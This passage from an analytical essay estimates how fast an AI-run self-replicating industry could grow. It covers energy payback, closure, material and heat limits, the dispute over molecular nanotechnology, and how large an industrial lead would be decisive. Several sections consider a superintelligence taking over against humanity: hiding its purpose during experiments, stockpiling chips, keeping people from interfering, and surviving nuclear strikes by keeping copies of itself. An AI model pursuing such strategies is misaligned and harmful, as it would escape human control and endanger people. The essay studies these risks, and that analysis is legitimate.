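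Nobody has built the lunar factory or anything close to it. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a version for the desert, with a large solar array and a colony of specialised machines called auxons that would run on sunlight and get their raw materials from dirt and air. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes suitcase-sized robots running on ceramic tracks between the solar panels, some of them scraping an inch of soil off the desert floor. A more recent design, from the LessWrong post *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, is a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and machine tools. One reader of the post objected that the design still needs an AI that can do a machinist's fiddly jobs, such as changing a worn cutting edge or clearing tangles of metal shavings. A superintelligence with good robot arms could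 presumably do those jobs, but it would still have to get the parts.

### Closure, and the parts that are hardest to make

Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a self-replicating system can make without outside supply. High closure is difficult because each part brings new needs. A lathe needs bearings, bearings need a grinding machine, and the grinding machine needs a motor, which needs insulated wire. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list ends only if making each part requires, on average, less than one part that isn't already on it. If *r* is that average,

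total kinds of part = kinds of part at the start ÷ (1 − *r*)

A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if *r* is 0.5, and with 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. Even if the list does end, the factory must still make enough of each part, and make them quickly enough.

The world economy already has full closure as long as people run it, because machines within it make all of its machines. Nobody knows how small an economy could be and still have full closure.

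Studies before NASA's estimated that factories in space could achieve 90 to 96 per cent closure. The rest, sometimes called "vitamin parts", was made up of light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. A ball bearing has to be round to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre, so the machine that makes it must also be very precise. Chips are even harder to make, because the machines in their long supply chain also contain chips and precision parts.

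NASA's group wanted the factory to make all its own materials and parts, so the design avoided many rare elements. It allowed 7 of the factory's 100 tonnes for making chips. This looks very optimistic now, since a single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs about 150 tonnes. Simple chips could control a pump or a motor, but they probably couldn't run the AI that directs the factory.

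Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues argue in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016) that industry that makes nearly all of its own parts is far easier to build than industry that makes all of them. They would land only about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over roughly 20 years. The first machines would build cruder ones, comparable to the technology of the 1700s, and each generation would improve on the last. Earth would at first supply complete machines, then boxes of electronics, then only chips. Chipmaking would come near the end, once lunar industry could build the equipment for it. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a less ambitious system, in which people operate the factory and Earth continues to supply most of its complicated machinery.

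The imports a factory needs for each doubling grow with its size. A 100-tonne factory that can make 96 per cent of its own parts by mass must import 4 tonnes for its first doubling. After ten doublings, it must import about 4,000 tonnes for the next one. This is why Metzger and colleagues want to build chip factories on the Moon eventually, despite the difficulty.

Another way to raise closure is to choose old, simple designs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) suggests that a self-copying machine could make nuclear reactors from lunar materials if it used a design like Magnox, a British reactor from the 1950s.

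An AI on Earth would have an easier start than any of these lunar factories. It would have air, water and an existing industry to buy from, and it wouldn't need full closure until it broke with its suppliers. Refusing to sell it chips could then seriously slow its growth. Stockpiling chips beforehand would be of limited help, because each doubling of the number of machines takes as many chips as all the existing machines contain. Even a stockpile of a thousand times as many chips as the machines contained at the start would last only about ten doublings.

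### How energy limits the doubling time

Binder takes up the speed of such an industry in the fourth part of his series. He allows decades of engineering progress but leaves out molecular nanotechnology, and he asks only how fast the energy supply could grow. His starting point is energy payback time, the time a power source needs to produce the energy that was spent on building it. If a solar panel costs 100 MJ to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if every other input were free, panels could not multiply faster than this allows:

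shortest doubling time = 0.693 × energy payback time

For the ten-day panel, the limit is about a week. Today's equipment is far slower. Binder estimates that in a fully automated economy running on present solar technology, the power sector would take 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build it, including the energy used to make everything it buys. Machine-tool makers would need only about a month to produce enough machine tools to replace their own, so energy would be the bottleneck.

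Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last 25 years outdoors. Following his earlier argument for flimsier equipment, Binder designs one to last a year. It is a plastic film that machines would unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples, and it weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In a sunny place the film would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and it would take about 4.1 MJ to make:

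4,100,000 joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 days

Industry also needs electricity at night and in places without much sun. Binder's design stores it in iron-air batteries, which release energy as iron rusts and take it in when the process runs backwards. They waste nearly half the energy they store, but iron ore costs almost nothing. Aluminium cables on steel towers carry the power to where it is needed. A system with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line has a payback time of about 10 days, of which the panels account for 1.8, the batteries for 2.0 and the electrical equipment for 6.6. Without batteries it would be 12 days, because the line would need much more metal to carry the whole midday peak.

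The next cost is the factories. A factory that runs for 30 years spreads the energy used to build it over an enormous output, but in an industry that doubles every two weeks the average factory is less than three weeks old. Binder therefore estimates how long each plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy spent on building it. A cell for smelting aluminium takes 16 days, and a plant for making the silicon switches in power converters takes 151. He combines 36 such processes into one equation for the growth rate *g*, in units per day. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage it is

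1 ÷ *g* = 10.4 + 154 × *g*

The 10.4 is what the payback time would be if factories took no resources to build. The second term accounts for building them, and it increases with the growth rate. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays lengthen this a little more. Copper refining takes a week, a new aluminium smelter has to heat up slowly so that its lining doesn't crack, and solar panels installed at sunset produce nothing until morning.

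| Design | Payback time (days) | Shortest doubling time, with factories (days) | The same, with delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

These figures assume that all the plants are close together. Binder finds that the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even with up to 12 days of transport at every link in the supply chain.

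His least believable assumption is that robots could build most of the factories in two or three weeks, and the slowest in five. Even Tesla's fast-built Shanghai factory took 168 days. With a build time of half a year, his equation for the last design gives a doubling time of about a month, and with a full year it gives about seven weeks. The limit changes so little because factories take a modest share of the energy. But if factories took a year to build, an industry that doubled every seven weeks would need well over a hundred times its working capacity under construction at any moment, and energy would no longer be its main problem.

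Some of the technology is also unproven. Companies don't yet make this kind of perovskite film on a large scale, and nobody has shown that the catalyst in the batteries would last a year. Binder used Claude to estimate the weight and build time of the plants, and he warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. But even if the plants were as heavy and elaborate as today's factories, the system would double in about 32 days instead of 13, before counting delays.

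These calculations apply only to the energy sector. They show that energy need not stop an industry from doubling every few weeks, but not that a whole industry could grow that fast. Binder calculates that if energy were free, an automated economy using present methods would double in about five and a half months instead of seven, because steel and machine tools would then limit its growth. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar film, and he thinks they could plausibly be slower still. He gives no equivalent limit for them because it would be much harder to work out from basic physics. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for doubling every week, which is faster than any of these four designs would allow once delays are included.

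### Thirty doublings

Everything humans have built, from roads to ships, weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. A self-replicating industry that started with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, the weight of 25 loaded lorries, would reach roughly that weight after 30 doublings, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

| Doubling time | To a million tonnes (10 doublings) | To a billion tonnes (20 doublings) | To 1.1 trillion tonnes (30 doublings) |
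|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 16 days | 5 months | 11 months | 16 months |

The 16-day row is the energy limit for the 1,000-kilometre design, or how quickly industry could grow if nothing else held it back. Binder expects a doubling time closer to six months from known methods used more cleverly.

Most of the growth comes at the end, so five doublings before the finish, the industry has only 3 per cent of its final mass. People then have five years to notice and respond if the industry doubles every year, but less than three months if it doubles every 16 days. Starting with a seed of a million tonnes instead of a thousand saves only ten doublings.

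Most of what people have built, by weight, is concrete, gravel and brick, which need no power to stay in place, whereas an industry that matched that weight would be made of machines that need power to run. NASA's lunar seed would need 17 kilowatts per tonne. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tonnes of machines would use about a thousand times as much power as the world does now, and three times as much as Binder's panels could supply if they covered all the land on Earth. An industry that needed as much power per tonne as NASA's would therefore stop growing before it completed thirty doublings.

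### Where growth on Earth would stop

Land can slow growth even before it runs out. A factory that spreads outward across the ground takes in new soil only at its edge, so its inner parts may run short of material. Freitas and Zachary discuss a geometrical argument that growth would then become quadratic, increasing with the square of the elapsed time instead of doubling at regular intervals. They reply that roads and conveyors could supply the middle, or that the factory could send seeds elsewhere.

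The world now uses about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts. The table shows what it would take to multiply that with Binder's solar power system, and how much the waste heat would warm the planet if the energy came from another source.

| Power supply | Doublings from today | Land under panels | Copper needed (million tonnes) | Warming from waste heat, if not solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 TW | 0 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.01 °C |
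| 100 TW | 2.5 | 1.7% | 88 | 0.05 °C |
| 1,000 TW | 5.8 | 17% | 884 | 0.5 °C |
| 6,000 TW | 8.4 | All of it | 5,269 | 3 °C |

About 980 million tonnes of known copper would be worth mining at present prices, so copper becomes a serious problem somewhere above 1,000 TW. The perovskite film also needs caesium and iodine, and known reserves of both would run out before the system reached 100 TW. Seawater contains far more iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks a film without caesium should be possible. Tin and nickel reserves would run out before 1,000 TW. Such shortages usually force a change of design or a search for poorer ores, which slows growth without ending it. The table counts only the power system, and the machines that used the power would need metal too.

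Waste heat is harder to avoid. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, estimates the effect by setting the heat arriving equal to the heat leaving. For an average square metre of the Earth's surface,

240 + *q* = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × *T*⁴

Here 240 is the sunlight absorbed, in watts, *q* is the heat that industry adds, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. Murphy adds 33 degrees to *T* for the greenhouse effect. At 6,000 TW, *q* is about 12 watts and the planet warms by 3 °C. Murphy shows that energy use can't keep growing by 2.3 per cent a year, because the oceans would reach boiling point in just over 400 years. If energy use doubled every year, growth would have to stop within about 14 years.

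His equation fits nuclear power better than solar, because it treats industrial energy as an addition to sunlight. The physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a rock-eating solar machine for the desert that would produce no waste heat, because it would use only energy that would have heated the desert anyway (*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the passage). This is a little too optimistic. If sand reflects 35 per cent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 per cent, the panel absorbs about 50 watts per square metre more than the sand would, which is slightly more than the electricity it delivers.

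Land, metals and heat would therefore end this kind of growth after roughly eight doublings of today's energy supply, unless the industry moved into space. The industry would then have hundreds of times the power that humanity now uses. A government would have to stop building much earlier, because solar panels compete with crops for sunny land and its population would otherwise starve. A system acting against humanity would not have that reason to leave farmland alone.

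## Molecular machines and the dispute over them

Binder's fastest designs still depend on smelters, cables and factories. Atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology, would build objects by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions, and its advocates think machines that work this way could double in number within hours. People who argue about it often fail to separate three questions: whether the machines are possible, whether a superintelligence could design them with few experiments, and whether the argument that a superintelligence could overpower humanity depends on them.

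### How cells build to instructions

Cells already do a version of this. A cell copies a gene from its DNA into a strand of messenger RNA, and a ribosome reads the strand three chemical letters at a time. Each triplet specifies one of about 20 amino acids, small molecules of roughly 10 to 25 atoms, and the ribosome adds that amino acid to the end of a growing chain. The finished chain folds into a protein, whose shape largely determines what it does. Some proteins are machines with moving parts. Kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second, and a flow of protons turns a rotor in ATP synthase.

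Yudkowsky and Soares call the ribosome a universal factory, at least for the building blocks of life, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Strictly, a ribosome only links amino acids. Cells make other materials, such as wood and bone, indirectly, using proteins that drive other reactions. But algae and trees show how much cells can build this way, and cells are an existence proof, a working example showing that a kind of machine is physically possible.

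### What Drexler proposed

The engineer K. Eric Drexler wanted machines that could build with far more than amino acids. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers" that could make almost anything, including more assemblers. *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, replaced them with desktop factories in which tiny conveyors and arms join small parts into larger ones. The essential step is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the exact spot where it should bond, whereas chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random.

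Small machines should also be fast. If the tip of an arm moves at a metre per second, a metre-long arm can make about one stroke a second, and an arm a millionth as long can make about a million. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes a proposed arm of a few million atoms, about 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) long. If it placed a million atoms a second, one per stroke, it would handle its own weight in a few seconds. A complete factory would take longer to copy itself, because it would contain much more than arms. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a doubling time of an hour for factories of the kind Drexler described.

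*Nanosystems* is exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what a machine not yet built could do. Drexler often chose designs because they were easy to analyse. For example, his computers used sliding diamond rods, which would be worse than electronics but easier to model. Some of his margins proved generous, as with an arm he sketched that needed millions of atoms, when a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596. His calculations are good evidence that such parts could work quickly if somebody built them and they kept their shape, but the calculations don't show how to make the first one.

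### Whether engineers could outdo evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biology is only a lower bound on what molecular machines could do, because evolution is a poor designer. It needs many generations to spread even a very useful mutation. If a mutation gives an advantage *s* in a population of *N*,

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2 × *s*

generations needed ≈ 2 × ln(*N*) ÷ *s*

A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes about 768 generations if it does. Evolution also has trouble with changes that help only in combination. If an improvement needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. This is why the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat still runs down the neck, round the aorta and back up, a route inherited from fish that an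 engineer could change in one step.

Their other argument is that an engineer could use stronger materials than protein. They compare the forces that keep a protein folded to static cling, and say these forces are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Weak forces suit evolution because a small change to a loosely folded protein often produces another protein that works, but an engineer could do without that advantage.

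Yudkowsky has sometimes put this more crudely, writing that van der Waals forces, rather than covalent bonds, hold proteins together. The chemistry is wrong. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, join a protein's amino acids into a chain, and breaking them typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole (a standard count of molecules). Hydrogen bonds, at around 10 kilojoules, and the tendency of the chain's oily parts to avoid water do much to keep the chain folded. Some proteins also have covalent links between their folds. Van der Waals forces, at roughly 0.4 to 4 kilojoules, are only part of what holds a protein together.

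Yudkowsky argues in his defence that a structure fails at its weakest joint, so steel beams held together with tape are only as strong as the tape. This explains why heat can ruin a protein's shape, but he underrates the best biological materials. In collagen and keratin, covalently bonded chains run the length of the fibre, and many weak bonds between neighbouring chains can together outlast a single strong one. Bone resists cracking at least as well as an ordinary single-crystal diamond, which is far harder but brittle. Weak bonds are also useful in a machine that has to let go of things. An enzyme grips a molecule, helps it react and releases it, which is difficult for a tool that can hold its load only by a covalent bond.

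How far machines can improve on biology therefore depends on the task. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds. But *The future of nanotechnology*, an article by the physicist Richard Jones, says that the molecular motors in muscle turn chemical energy into movement with "astonishingly high efficiencies". In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014*, he says that artificial molecular machines are unlikely to outperform organisms at their own tasks. He may well be right, but a superintelligence would also want machines for jobs that no organism does, such as running computer chips.

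### Drexler against Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. He argued that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held, because the atoms would bond to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men on this question.

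Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours. Smalley answered that something like an enzyme would need water, and so could never make steel, copper or crystals of silicon. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, and holding them in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but seldom the desired one, and he expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short.

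Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) notes that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves single atoms and molecules in experiments, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of the proposal. But Moriarty also sees no reason why schemes that Drexler worked out for a carefully chosen system should extend to practically every element. Smalley's doubt about the list of reactions has therefore held up much better than his argument about fingers.

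### Richard Jones's objections

Jones accepts that molecular machines are possible, since cells contain them, but doubts that tiny versions of ordinary machinery would work. *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, sets out the problems as research questions.

Heat makes everything at this scale shake. The typical wobble of an arm's tip depends on the arm's stiffness:

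wobble = √(*k* × *T* ÷ stiffness)

*k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature; at room temperature their product is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of an atom's width. An arm a hundred times less stiff wobbles by about the width of an atom. Jones agrees that Drexler's arm could be stiff enough, but points out that its mountings and every other part would shake too.

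The parts might also change shape. Atoms on a bare surface often rearrange themselves, and some small diamond clusters have a graphite-like coating. Friction would make this worse by heating the parts, and the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* that Jones could compare with detailed simulations were much too low. The machinery would need an almost perfect vacuum, yet it would have to let in raw materials while keeping out nearly every molecule of water and oxygen. Drexler had only rough sketches of the motor and of the valve that would admit the materials.

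In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied to a later article by Jones that several of his points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". That is fair, since none of his objections proves the machines impossible. But a design can fail because of one unsolved challenge, and the last one Jones raised, finding a route from present technology to the first such machine, is still the hardest. Drexler favours starting with soft, protein-like machines in water and using them to build hard ones. Jones told GiveWell that it was completely unclear how to make that transition, though he couldn't rule it out on technical grounds.

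### What laboratories have managed

The US National Academies reviewed molecular manufacturing at the request of Congress and took neither side. Its National Research Council committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but found few experiments to support the key ideas. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also noted that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it".

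Errors show why those unknown figures matter. If a machine misplaces a fraction *p* of its parts and a product has *n* of them,

chance of a flawless product ≈ e^(−*n* × *p*)

At one mistake per million parts, only about one in 22,000 products with ten million parts each would be flawless. Cells cope by checking and repairing their work, and an artificial factory would have to do the same or use designs that tolerate faults.

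The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, made the most direct attempt to build Drexler's kind of machine. titotal (2023), a physicist who simulates materials at this scale and writes under that pen name, describes the project in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The group hoped to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. It began by trying to solve a much smaller problem, which was how to use a tool to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In simulations, the atoms bonded to the surface easily, but pulling the tool away often pulled them off again. With the better of two tools, this happened in four attempts out of five. In a later simulation, the tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

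Experiments could not settle the dispute. Moriarty's team, the only experimental group in the project, spent ten months on diamond but got only a few poor images of its surface, so the researchers couldn't have told whether they had placed the atoms correctly. They had more success after moving to silicon, with which they made a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used such tools to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) likewise describes the field as in its early stages.

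Other kinds of atomic precision have gone further. By 2004 Australian scientists could put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon, and in 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, a company that grew out of that work, reported an 11-qubit processor made this way. Chemists have built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and puts it down elsewhere when they change the acidity of the solution. Researchers can also fold DNA into boxes and simple robots, one of which targeted tumours in mice. These are real advances, but none is close to a factory that can copy itself.

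### How many experiments a superintelligence would need

Slow progress by a few human teams is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. *If Anyone Builds It* describes designing molecular machines as mostly a thinking problem, with a fairly short testing phase. If that is right, faster thinking would speed up the work enormously.

The main obstacle is that exact simulation is impractical. Describing *n* interacting quantum particles exactly, each with two possible states, takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, which they have to check against experiments. titotal adds that even approximate calculations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and that little in the theory indicated how hard it would be to image diamond.

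Protein folding is an encouraging precedent for the other side. For decades biologists worked out most protein shapes by experiment, and then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict many of them accurately without solving the quantum equations. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured. A superintelligence could use those data to design new proteins, but it would have no such data for diamond gears. I therefore expect Drexler's hard machines to need many more experiments than improved biological ones.

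Kokotajlo, who collected the conquistador examples, debated this with titotal in the comments on the essay. He asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years if an obedient country ran their laboratories. He guessed that they would have about a 50 per cent chance of building some very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5 per cent chance of building one from diamond-like material. titotal thought it more than 95 per cent likely that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but doubted that even this many superintelligences could build it in a few years. titotal argued that human technicians would work at human speed and that an automated laboratory would take years to build. Kokotajlo thought the laboratory might take less than a year.

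He admitted that his 50 per cent was little more than a guess and said the same of titotal's numbers. That seems right, since Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive, and experiments since then have not settled these questions. Much also depends on whether the AI has to hide its purpose. If it had a country's laboratories, it could run thousands of experiments at once, but in secret it could run far fewer.

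### How fast such machines could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar make nanotechnology the last stage of *The Industrial Explosion* because small things are generally quicker to build than large ones. They doubt that anything as simple as a bacterium could rebuild a whole economy, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they take days or weeks as a rough limit on how fast machines could double. The comparison is loose because the machines would also have to make things that animals don't, such as computer chips.

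They also extrapolate from the way costs fall as production grows. If robots start with a doubling time of a year and their number grows a billionfold, the middle estimate brings the doubling time down to a few hours and the cautious one to a few days. The most aggressive estimate brings it below a second, which is absurd and shows that such a long extrapolation is weak evidence.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) examines an extreme case that people often call "grey goo", in which runaway replicators consume the living world. It considers what would limit them, including their need for energy and chemical elements, how fast they could spread, their waste heat and people's readiness to stop them. Freitas assumed that machines feeding on living matter would need about 100 megajoules to process each kilogram. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C,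 they would take about 20 months to consume the living world. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

Freitas's best-known figure is for airborne machines that would live on sunlight and take carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, he calculated that they could black out the sky and consume the biosphere in less than three days. Freitas took this as the fastest possible rate, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that lighter machines could multiply faster. He had made shielding most of each machine's weight because he assumed, following *Nanosystems*, that a single radiation strike would disable it. Other assumptions in his paper were optimistic, so they treat three days as a middle estimate. They suggest that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, and is almost surely not three years.

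A rough calculation, separate from Freitas's own, shows why the answer is so uncertain. A layer of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre, so making a square metre of it at 100 MJ per kilogram takes 350,000 joules. Average sunlight at the ground is about 200 watts per square metre. If the machines used a tenth of it, their energy payback time would be about 4.9 hours, and Binder's formula gives a doubling time of 3.4 hours. Starting from one machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, covering the Earth would take 89 doublings, or about 12 days. If the machines used all the sunlight, it would take 30 hours.

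Both figures leave out the time the machines would need to spread. Winds take a week or more to carry anything round the world and much longer to mix the air of the two hemispheres, so machines that started in one place and drifted could not cover the planet in three days. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a shortage of materials could slow any replicator that needed a scarce element. Freitas and Merkle thought that defences against replicators should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop. All these estimates also assume a working machine, which is the main point in dispute.

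### Whether the wider argument needs them

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even in a world without nanotechnology, and the book's takeover story deliberately avoids giving the AI any general ability to build with atomic precision. They still expect a superintelligence to have nanotechnology or something at least as powerful, so they don't consider nanotechnology a far-fetched example. Even if Smalley was right about everything, his objections would refute only that expectation.

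A takeover without nanotechnology would be slower and harder. Instead of microscopic factories, the AI would need the robots, mines and power stations described in the previous sections, and it would have to keep people cooperating, or at least keep them from interfering, for the years it took to build them.

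## When an industrial lead becomes decisive

If two economies grow at the same speed and one starts earlier, the later one stays a fixed number of doublings behind for as long as growth lasts:

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(*L*/*D*)

If both sides' industries double at the same rate, the leader's production is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's, where *L* is the head start and *D* is the doubling time. With yearly doubling, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the follower's production, as Binder points out. If industry doubled every 16 days, the energy limit for one of his designs, a two-month head start would allow 3.8 doublings and give the leader about 14 times the follower's production.

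| Doubling time | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 years | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 16 days | 14 | about 2,700 | Growth reaches physical limits first |

The top row uses Binder's figure for the first doubling of today's economy. A two-year lead would therefore mean only 40 per cent more output during the slow start, but four times as much once both sides were doubling every year.

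A rival that never automates falls behind much faster. National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If two countries start at the same size and one begins to double every year, it will be about 28 times as large as the other after five years and about 800 times as large after ten. At that rate, a country that starts with 1 per cent of world output would overtake everyone else combined in about seven years.

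Limits on land, metals and waste heat would stop growth on Earth after roughly eight doublings of today's energy supply. A follower two years behind could then catch up two years later, but only if the leader had left it enough resources to build with. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader might make a temporary advantage permanent by buying up minerals and power station sites before others realize their value.

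### Whether the rest of the world could keep up

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether a country could win this way without attacking anybody. Davidson thinks growth might speed up as it goes, because a larger economy could build more AI workers, who would make it grow faster still. He uses this formula for an economy that starts at size *Y*₀:

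size after *t* years = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Suppose one economy starts at size 2, another at size 1, and *k* is 0.05. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years and eleven times after nine. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year ten, so it can only describe growth before some limit takes hold. But it shows how a modest lead could widen without any difference in policy or skill.

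Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already do. Davidson thinks the United States might reach about 70 per cent on its own if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's.

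He is more convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. They can take apart a robot, hire away engineers or train their own AI on the leader's outputs, all of which is much cheaper than inventing everything themselves. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he doubts that American companies would stop selling it.

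That doubt matters less if a superintelligence runs the leading industry. It would have no competing firms to restrain and few human employees who could leak anything. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a similar point about spies. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest, provided nobody attacks it or cuts off its trade.

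*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sceptical about large leads, because well-resourced states may be able to steal a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. A thief with the skill to use and improve the stolen model could catch up in software at once. However, the theft would not provide any factories. A country with a quarter as many machines as its rival would still have a quarter as many after stealing the rival's AI, though it could then keep the gap from widening.

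A country's lead also won't protect its people unless they control the AI that produces it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that at most one state can win such a race, and that humanity could lose control of AI altogether during it.

### How large a lead has to be

No single ratio of industrial output decides wars. During the Second World War the United States built about 300,000 military aircraft, four times Japan's total of about 76,000, but it still took almost four years to win the war in the Pacific.

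Better technology can decide a battle faster than greater numbers. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery faced a Sudanese army about twice its size. It killed more than 10,000 people in a morning and lost about 50. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's might have technology 30 years ahead, enough for military dominance. This roughly matches the past, when economies took about 30 years to double and much of their growth came from better technology. It fits Binder's industrial explosion less well, because growth there comes from building more of the same machines, so a country could have twice as many drones as its rival without having better ones.

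The stronger side has also lost many wars. The American economy was about a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's when the United States withdrew in 2021, and well over a hundred times the size of North Vietnam's when American troops left in 1973. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998 and found that the weaker side won almost 30 per cent of them, including more than half of those fought after 1950.

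These defeats are the best historical evidence against a simple argument from industrial output, but in most of them the stronger side was fighting far from home for limited aims, and its voters or leaders could decide that winning wasn't worth the lives and money. The weaker side often had powerful allies, as North Vietnam had the Soviet Union and China. The stronger side also usually wanted a working country at the end, with inhabitants who accepted its government. An AI that needed human workers would need similar cooperation, and sabotage could hurt it badly. An AI that didn't need people could ignore the villages and hold the mines, ports and power stations. Guerrillas have worn down many occupiers, but the Viet Cong, for example, never threatened industry in the United States.

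Nuclear weapons also make it harder to say when an industrial lead is decisive. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its bombs make an invasion very dangerous, and a fourfold lead in steel and drones would not change that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that the advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". For that, the leader would need to find and disable nearly all of its opponents' weapons, intercept them, or accept the losses. Nobody has shown that the first two are possible. The third is easier to imagine for an AI than for a government, because an AI could keep copies of itself in many places and wouldn't have to answer to the people whose cities were destroyed.

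A modest lead in production would probably not be decisive by itself against nuclear-armed states. A hundredfold lead very plausibly would be, if the superintelligence also had better weapons and no population to protect. For leads between these, the outcome depends heavily on how and when people respond.

### What people could do, and until when

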